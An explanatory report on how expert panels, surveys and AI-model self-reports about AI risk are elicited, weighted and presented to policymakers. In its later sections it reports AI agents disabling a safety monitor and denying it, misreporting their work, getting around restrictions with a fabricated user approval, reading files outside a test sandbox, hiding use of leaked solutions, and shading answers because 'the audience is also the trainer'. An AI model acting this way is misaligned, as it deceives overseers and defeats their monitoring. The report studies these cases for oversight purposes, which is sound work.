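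| Expert | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 67% |
| B | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 32% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but 8 of the 20 answers fell outside them, when about 2 should have, so C has almost no influence. Very wide ranges also score poorly. If all 20 answers fell inside an expert's ranges, split evenly between the two middle bins (0, 10, 10, 0), the calibration score would be only 0.24, and the informativeness score would be low too.

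Cooke's full method also drops experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. With a cut-off of 0.05, expert C would be dropped and the other two would have 68% and 32% of the weight.

### Does weighting beat a plain average?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies with 530 experts. It set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked the results on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

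They measured success by calibration multiplied by informativeness, the quantity that Cooke's weights reward. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons for using this measure and for testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Using separate questions answers only the second criticism. On calibration alone, equal weights did a little better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights scored higher overall because they produced narrower ranges.

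Hanea and colleagues used a different measure, the Brier score, in a forecasting tournament on world events. Cooke's weights slightly improved the score of their best group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evidence suggests that weighting often helps, though probably by less than 42 wins out of 49 would imply. It should help most when a panel includes some bad forecasters. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports this pattern for panels of language models, where equal weights did well when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable ones joined.

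How the organiser averages the experts' answers can matter as much as the weight each expert gets. For one test question, a panel of 48 food-safety experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of the experts' median estimates was 533. When Cooke and colleagues combined the experts' full probability distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to 200, even with equal weights. An organiser who collects only best guesses can't use this method.

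Test questions can also mislead when they are related to each other. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration, but that test assumes the questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that questions often share a cause, such as the same economic shock in several countries, so one surprise makes an expert wrong many times. In Calleo's simulations, the test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A panel on AI would be especially prone to this problem if its test questions were all about the past year's models, since a single unexpected advance could make good forecasters look bad.

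Experts have little reason to shade their answers about ground beef or last year's test scores, but they may have strong reasons to do so when asked whether their employer's next model is dangerous. Like a reporter trained on easy questions, an expert can earn trust on questions whose answers the organiser already knows and then answer less honestly on the rest.

### Delphi and the value of discussion

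In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually without talking to one another. The method doesn't weight experts by performance. Anonymity protects people who disagree with a powerful colleague. Hanea and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that accuracy can improve over the rounds but often doesn't, and that experts' answers may converge without becoming more accurate. Feedback seems to help more when it includes experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

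This is why the IDEA protocol adds discussion. In the tournament, most participants' Brier scores improved after discussion, and those who contributed more comments and sources tended to be more accurate. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. The participants also had no employer to protect and little reason to hide what they knew.

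Their ranges also narrowed after discussion, but participants who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate. Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that how closely experts agree does not predict how well their panel performs.

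## What surveys of AI experts have found, and how wording changed the answers

An official without the time or money to run an expert panel can use existing surveys. The results depend heavily on who answered and on the exact wording of the questions, and people who quote the numbers often leave out both.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get better forecasts from people, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute sends panellists new questions each month and plans to continue through 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members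 of the American public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three rounds produced 1.7 million words of explanation.

If a survey recruits new people each time, its results may change only because different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same panel again may help separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The answers use a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74% of participants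 moved by no more than one level.

### What the panel said about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so the 62% is not a forecast of anything close to extinction.

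The institute also asked when the event would happen if it happened at all, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would be by 2035. Quoting this as "a 50% chance by 2035" leaves out the condition that the event happens at all. Multiplying the 50% by the median probability that the event ever happens gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035.

A separate question concerned a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Panellists answered once for a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and once for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

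| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%, so they attributed most of that risk to AI.

The institute describes the difference between the rows as roughly fivefold. The panellists said what they expect in each kind of world, and a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more rivalry between countries. The difference therefore doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five.

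Small details of wording can also decide whether a forecast comes true. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

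The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits, so it doesn't update the risk figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

### When 23% was not a probability

Combining the table's two rows into one overall risk requires knowing how likely each scenario is. In November 2025 the institute seemed to have published those probabilities. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the post introducing it presented the average expert as giving a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The third scenario was moderate progress.

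The institute had instead asked the panellists to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

Readers pointed out two problems. First, the words "best match" had disappeared. Panellists had only three scenarios to choose from, so anyone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have had to count that outcome as "slow". The more serious problem was that a share of votes isn't a probability. One commenter under *Introducing LEAP* compared it to an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

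Three invented forecasters show how much the published number could conceal:

| Forecaster | Chance that progress is rapid | Share who will say "rapid" if it is | Share who will say "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| B | 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| C | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |

Forecaster B's answer, for example, is 0.10 × 86% + 0.90 × 16% = 23%. All three forecasters answer 23%, although A thinks rapid progress is a real possibility and C is sure it won't happen. C answers 23% only because C expects some colleagues to misjudge the situation or read the scenario differently.

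It wasn't even clear that panellists should report an average. Suppose a panellist sees a 51% chance that everybody will call progress rapid and a 49% chance that nobody will. The best answer is 51% if the penalty is the square of the error, but 100% if the penalty is the size of the error.

One of the report's authors defended the question, arguing that nobody will be able to look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", so the panel's later vote gives the institute an answer to score forecasts against and a way to reward accuracy. (The previous section describes the strengths and weaknesses of scoring people against each other.) The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that LEAP has many other questions with clearer outcomes. The author immediately agreed that "best match" should go back in, but at first maintained that the results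 could still be called probabilities.

This is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it doesn't justify how the institute first reported the answers. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the post to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

Like other schemes that score people against each other, the question also gives experts no reason to use knowledge that the rest of the panel will still lack in 2030.

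In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that avoids confusing shares with probabilities. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that outperforms a very good professional at most of the work in every desk-based occupation. It asked experts for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%, though this is still a forecast of what a panel will say. The institute summarises the experts' median forecast as AGI "by 2050", but that date assumes AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability they give to AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

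### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The wording of a question can matter far more when the probabilities are small. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. By the end, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

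For comparison, the institute put the same questions to 912 college graduates it had recruited online. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then surveyed people from this sample again, but gave them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the *X* in "1 in *X*". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

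Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed this result with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and chosen whichever listed number seemed to express that. People who think in percentages may do the same with 1% or 2%. Karger also recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that AI would cause extinction at about 15%.

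The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also isn't direct evidence about experts, because when Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the second version on specialists or superforecasters. Their answers would probably change less, since they have thought about the subject or are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the graduates was so large that even a much weaker one would matter for figures like the 0.08% in LEAP's ninth wave.

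Karger thinks researchers can find out which wording works best by testing it on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges.

### Tasks and occupations

Wording can affect experts' answers too. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, it asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap surprised the organisers, who had no firm explanation for it.

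In the same edition, researchers who estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

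Wording doesn't explain every change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the forecast date for tasks moved from 2061 in the survey's first edition to 2047 in the 2023 edition. The surveyed researchers may have learned from recent progress, or they may have followed an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, a range that includes the 24 years from 2023 to 2047.

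### Three per cent and 77 per cent

Two recent surveys seem to contradict each other about how worried AI researchers are. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found that only 3% were most worried about existential risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

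| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of recent AI papers, including people who apply AI in other fields | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 people with machine-learning experience, two-thirds of them academics | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
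| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from leading conferences | The probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% |

The same researcher could give all three answers without contradiction. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening, and still want colleagues to take catastrophes seriously.

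The 3% also looks less striking beside the other answers O'Donovan and colleagues collected, because no single worry dominated. The most common, malicious use, accounted for 10.6%, and jobs for 7.1%. The researchers counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, though some people with that worry presumably had catastrophes in mind. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers have many different concerns, but it can't show how many of them think extinction is a real possibility. The answers date from June and July 2024, so they are older than the paper suggests.

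O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for hiding their uncertainty behind probabilities. The second criticism is fair, since a median of 5% could come from a group who nearly all say 5% or from one split between 0% and 50%. But answers to an open question about one worry don't show how likely people think anything is.

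Agreement with a general statement of concern is weaker evidence of concern than it looks. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both this statement and the general one.

Field attributes the disagreement to two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. People in the other cluster expect advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation. People in the first cluster also knew less about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

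Field concludes that better communication should start with these concepts. That may help, but the survey doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who knew the arguments still disagreed about AI risk. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and their views hardly converged. Yet both groups thought there was about a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group said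 40% and the sceptics 30%. The groups disagreed mainly about when AI would become dangerous, which a survey can't show if it only asks about the years up to 2100.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to the AI results that later occurred:

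| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. For climate technology, both expected too much. Specialists predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

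*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, had already raised the possibility that AI experts can't foresee progress at all, since political experts had once done worse than crude extrapolation. It gave two reasons for hope: long-run technical progress is often regular, and combining many forecasts usually improves them. The tournament supports the second reason, because the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, and even the median didn't clearly beat the formula.

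At least one of LEAP's own forecasts also appears to have underestimated AI progress. In the eighth wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

If AI progress keeps exceeding these forecasts, the "rapid" row of the risk table is the more relevant one, but that doesn't make the 10% figure reliable. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions barely correlated with their views on long-run risk, so track records don't yet give a reason to trust the worried over the unworried, or the reverse.

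### What people don't tell a survey

Most people invited to these surveys never answer. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors, and 5,318 of them (about 5%) finished the survey. Field's survey had a 10% response rate. People with strong views may be more likely to reply, and people whose employers discourage them from discussing risk may be less likely.

Experts who do answer may still not say everything they think. The institute compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not far above the 20 or so expected by chance. The industry group may think like the others, but the data would look the same if its members had shaded their answers towards what outsiders consider sensible. For questions about 2100, any reward for accuracy would come too late to correct such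 shading.

Some beliefs that seem hidden have been in print for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, and many readers were shocked to learn that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Many respondents had already given similar estimates in AI Impacts' surveys. However, a probability in a survey doesn't show whether a respondent thinks their employer is acting wrongly, or whether they are close to resigning over it.

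When people are afraid to answer a question, a list experiment can partly solve the problem. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer is taking unacceptable risks". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive one, and hardly anyone has revealed whether they do. The method needs hundreds of respondents to give a useful estimate, and LEAP has only 20 from the leading AI companies.

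## Putting what models and experts believe before policymakers

Officials rarely see a survey's full results or a model's activations. They usually read a sentence in a summary, such as "the model reports no hidden goals" or "experts consider the risk low". Such a sentence can be accurate and still leave out how the conclusion was reached.

### What a model's word is worth

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had removed a safety monitor during an internal coding task and then told the user that it hadn't. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for its agents' behaviour. The agent may have lied, or it may have lost track of its own work. Either way, people could disprove the denial by checking whether the monitor was still there, but a model's statement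 about its goals is harder to check.

AI companies describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the model's answers about itself mainly to assess its welfare, in case it has interests that matter morally. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, using 41 opening questions with about 25 interviews on each. Mythos 5.1's ratings averaged 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They differed by only 0.69 points between interviewers who pushed it towards positive answers and those who pushed it towards negative ones.

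Consistent answers may not be honest, since training could teach a model to say pleasant things consistently. Mythos 5.1 raised this possibility itself in 93.9% of its responses. Anthropic suggests that the model may have picked up the warning from training texts that discuss the problem, and doesn't think it comes from advanced self-awareness. Three copies of the model read a draft of the chapter, and all objected to that passage. In another interview, during training, the model said it would soften criticism of Anthropic because "the audience is also the trainer". That is the incentive in the "yes men" model, although the statement is also a self-report.

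A model's answers also depend on what it has been given to read. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi notes that Opus 5 put the chance that it deserves moral consideration for its own sake at 41%. After Anthropic gave it internal documents and a draft of the system card, its estimates fell to between 15% and 35%. People also change their minds after reading, but anyone who quotes such a figure should say what the model had been given.

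For its conclusions about safety, Anthropic relies mostly on other evidence:

| Evidence | What it showed about the model | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use inside the company | It got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, once by quoting an approval that the user had never written | Misbehaviour that the automated monitor doesn't recognise |
| Screening of training runs for false reports | It misreported its own work in 0.18% of the runs used to compare models | Subtler falsehoods, because the screen flags only clear-cut ones |
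| About 4,100 simulated investigations | It behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 | Behaviour too rare to appear |
| Descriptions of its activations | It sometimes seemed to know that it was making something up | Anything the descriptions omit or get wrong |
| Tests by outside partners | It read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials | Situations the partners didn't try |

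An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and said that one strategy had won "in my runs". The transcript alone showed that this was false, because the model couldn't run code in that conversation. The descriptions of its activations referred to an invented experiment, which is some evidence that the model knew the claim was false and so was lying.

Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. When instructed to assert a falsehood, such as that the moon landing was faked, it sometimes recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false, judged the request harmless and complied. It also withheld information in coding tasks where somebody had accidentally left the solution among the files. In 70.1% of cases, it used the solution without telling the user.

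Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low".

Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5, the previous model, to compare a draft of the safety chapter with internal Slack discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate but noted that it covered two other worrying observations only in aggregate. The company replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe them. The specific complaint is more useful to an official than the general praise because someone can follow it up.

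A company's risk report combines such findings into an argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 starts from what earlier models and their training would lead people to expect, adds the results of safety tests, and then argues that the model could not have undermined those tests. Without that last step, good results might only mean that the model knew how to pass. That argument has become harder to defend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models, released in November, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

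Anthropic now argues that each new model's risk is low by listing what has changed since the last one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the risk is still low, but fears that this format could let the company keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible. If each of ten updates lowered confidence in the argument by 3%, confidence would fall by about a quarter, though no single update would look important. An official can ask when the company last made the full argument from scratch.

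### Rewriting a reassuring sentence

Suppose a draft briefing says: "The model confirms it has no hidden goals." The word "confirms" assumes that the model knows its goals and reports them honestly, which is what the official needs to find out. A better version, with invented details about the questioning, would be:

> Researchers trained a copy of the model to be honest, then asked it about its goals 200 times in ten wordings. It never mentioned a hidden goal. When other researchers used similar training on an older model that they knew had a hidden goal, that model answered honestly only 36% of the time, so this method can easily miss one.

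The 36% comes from the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier. Suppose the official starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always says so. After one denial, the chance of a hidden goal is

(0.10 × 0.64) / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90) ≈ 6.6%

The denial is weak evidence. The other 199 would lower the figure further, but not by as much as 199 independent tests would. The miss rate is also uncertain, since it comes from one test model, and a newer model might be better at hiding things.

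If nobody has measured how often a method misses what it is meant to detect, the briefing should say so. "We don't know how often this test would miss a hidden goal" is more useful to an official than "no evidence of hidden goals".

Where a finding appears in a document matters too. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that Anthropic had disclosed declines in safety, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Companies can put bad news where busy readers will see it, as in the summary at the front of the Mythos 5.1 card, which mentions that the model is less honest under pressure.

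### When experts disagree

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, often describes a disagreement instead of settling it. It reports that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect lower employment and wages. It also describes disagreement about loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Some experts find the scenarios implausible, while others find them likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the results would be.

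Telling an official that "some" experts hold one view and "others" hold another is much better than offering a compromise that nobody believes. The official can see that there are two views and ask each side for its reasons. But "some" and "others" could describe an even split or a lone dissenter, and they don't show how far apart the two sides are.

A single agreed number can hide disagreement within a panel. Suppose six members of a ten-person panel put the risk of some accident at 1% and four put it at 20%. The average is 8.6%, which no member estimated, and the median is 1%. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 5%, policymakers would take it if they relied on the average but not if they relied on the median. An agreed sentence such as "the risk is low but not negligible" wouldn't show them that the panel would split over the decision.

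The sentence also doesn't explain why the experts disagree. The four pessimists may have tested the system themselves, or they may expect a later version to be much more capable. If they tested it, the official should ask to see their results, and if they have a later version in mind, which version the licence covers. A fuller sentence would be only a few words longer: "Six of the ten put the risk near 1%, and the four who had tested the system put it near 20%."

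### Finding out what the reader already believes

A reader can misunderstand even a precise sentence by fitting it into a mistaken picture of how things work. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental-models method to find such mistakes before anyone prints a leaflet or sends a briefing. It has five steps:

1. Map the experts' reasoning as a diagram, with arrows showing what affects what.
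2. Interview 20 to 30 people like the intended readers. Start with an open request, such as "Tell me about radon", and avoid supplying facts or technical terms.
3. Compare their answers with the map to find what they are missing or have wrong. A questionnaire can then show how common each mistake is.
4. Draft a text that deals with the mistakes most likely to affect the reader's decision, and ask experts to check it.
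5. Test the draft on new readers and revise it.

Radon is a radioactive gas that can seep into houses from the ground. It decays within days, so a homeowner can solve the problem by keeping more of it from building up. But the researchers found that some people thought radon would contaminate a house permanently, as they imagined other radioactive substances would, so testing for it seemed pointless to them. A leaflet that only explained how dangerous radon is could have made these people feel more helpless.

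The team tested two of its own leaflets against one from the US Environmental Protection Agency. When asked what to do about a high radon level, roughly half of the people who read the agency's leaflet didn't know or thought nothing would work. Nearly all of those who read the team's leaflets knew they could hire a contractor.

To prepare a briefing on ELK, an interviewer might ask officials how a company would find out that its AI had concealed something. An official who says "They would look in the code" probably imagines that programmers wrote the model's goals there. Honesty tests would make little sense to that official, so the briefing should first explain that training adjusts a huge set of numbers, and that nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from them.

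The method works best when experts agree on the map. AI researchers who see future systems as controllable tools would draw a different map from those who expect systems to resist being switched off. In that case, a briefing writer should draw both maps and mark where they differ, because a merged map would have the same fault as the 8.6% average.

### How blunt should an adviser be?

Some advisers understand their readers well and still discuss a milder danger than the one that worries them. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to this in the 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks AI is likely to kill everyone if companies keep building more powerful systems, and he urges people who share such fears to state them plainly, "even (and perhaps especially)" if they work in AI policy.

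One of Soares's reasons is that listeners take an idea less seriously if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. Another is that mild proposals can look suspicious, because someone who believed that everyone might die would probably ask for more than annual safety reports. Soares thinks this hurt SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance treated AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry or a gift to established companies, which suggested to Soares that nobody had conveyed the real worry. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits the episode fits both views.

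One objection from critics is that a speaker who treats a claim as obvious may persuade people without giving them any reason to believe it, and the claim isn't obvious to most officials. Soares answers that "courage" refers to what people say, not to their tone, and that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

Others point out that many people in the field don't hold Soares's view. Someone who thinks there is a real risk and that society should do more about it is being candid when they say so. One critic who puts the danger at about 25% would not tell officials that AI development "should stop", because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. An official who hears a cautious statement therefore can't tell, without asking, whether the speaker holds a moderate view or is afraid to state a stronger one.

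In 2023, one researcher feared that if powerful AI took decades to arrive, politicians who had staked their reputations on warnings about extinction would look foolish, and nobody would listen when the danger became real. Others replied that the warnings wouldn't look silly because AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime. AI's rapid progress since then supports that reply. But a prediction of disaster by a particular year could still turn out wrong and damage trust in the people who made it.

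Research on weather warnings suggests a partial remedy. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people used overnight forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Some evidence suggested that false alarms made them less willing to follow advice, but slightly reducing the number made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved their trust in the advice and their decisions. An adviser who gives an event a one in four chance has less to explain if it doesn't happen than one who says it will.

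Soares is probably right that people shouldn't replace their real worry with one they think will sound respectable. They don't have to be as alarmed as Soares to follow this advice. Someone could say, "I think there is about a 5% chance that this kills most people, and I would still delay it," though that may be harder to say than a confident prediction of doom or a remark about cyberattacks.

### What happens in briefings

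Most of the evidence about how lawmakers react to warnings about AI comes from people who want them to act on those warnings. For example, MIRI's essay describes a dinner where Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest comment was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

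Soares also lists responses to a forthcoming book on the subject that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would yet do so in public. Soares acknowledges that the public responses are filtered in this way. The responses suggest that blunt claims don't always end a conversation, but they aren't evidence that such claims change votes.

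ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, has held many more meetings. One of its staff briefed over 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and reported that few were up to date on the risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported the group's campaign for binding rules, which is better evidence than polite agreement in a meeting. But their support doesn't show that the blunt message persuaded them, because those who accepted a meeting may already have been interested, and AI was in the news throughout.

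Another advocate, who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, described less encouraging meetings in 2026 and warned readers to discount the account because of that role. Even after a new AI model had shown striking hacking abilities, officials asked whether it was just hype or worried only about cyberattacks. The advocate also cited a count of 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

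This advocate also saw organisations soften their message. About ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They hoped to get a hearing first and feared that officials who disputed one danger would dismiss the whole submission. The tactic may have been sensible, but officials who read only the submission could not have learned which risks worried the groups.

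None of these accounts compares a blunt briefing with a mild one. A group could do that by randomly assigning the offices of 200 legislators to one version or the other, then having an outsider count how many asked for a second meeting or raised the subject in public. The group should also test what officials remembered, since a briefing might alarm an official who didn't understand it.

### A private belief in dispute

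In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, several people who still worked there spoke openly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing advanced AI, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Parmy Olson's column *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* treats such candour as evidence of a contradiction, since the company kept building what its staff feared. Experts who state a frightening belief should expect officials to ask why they act as they do.

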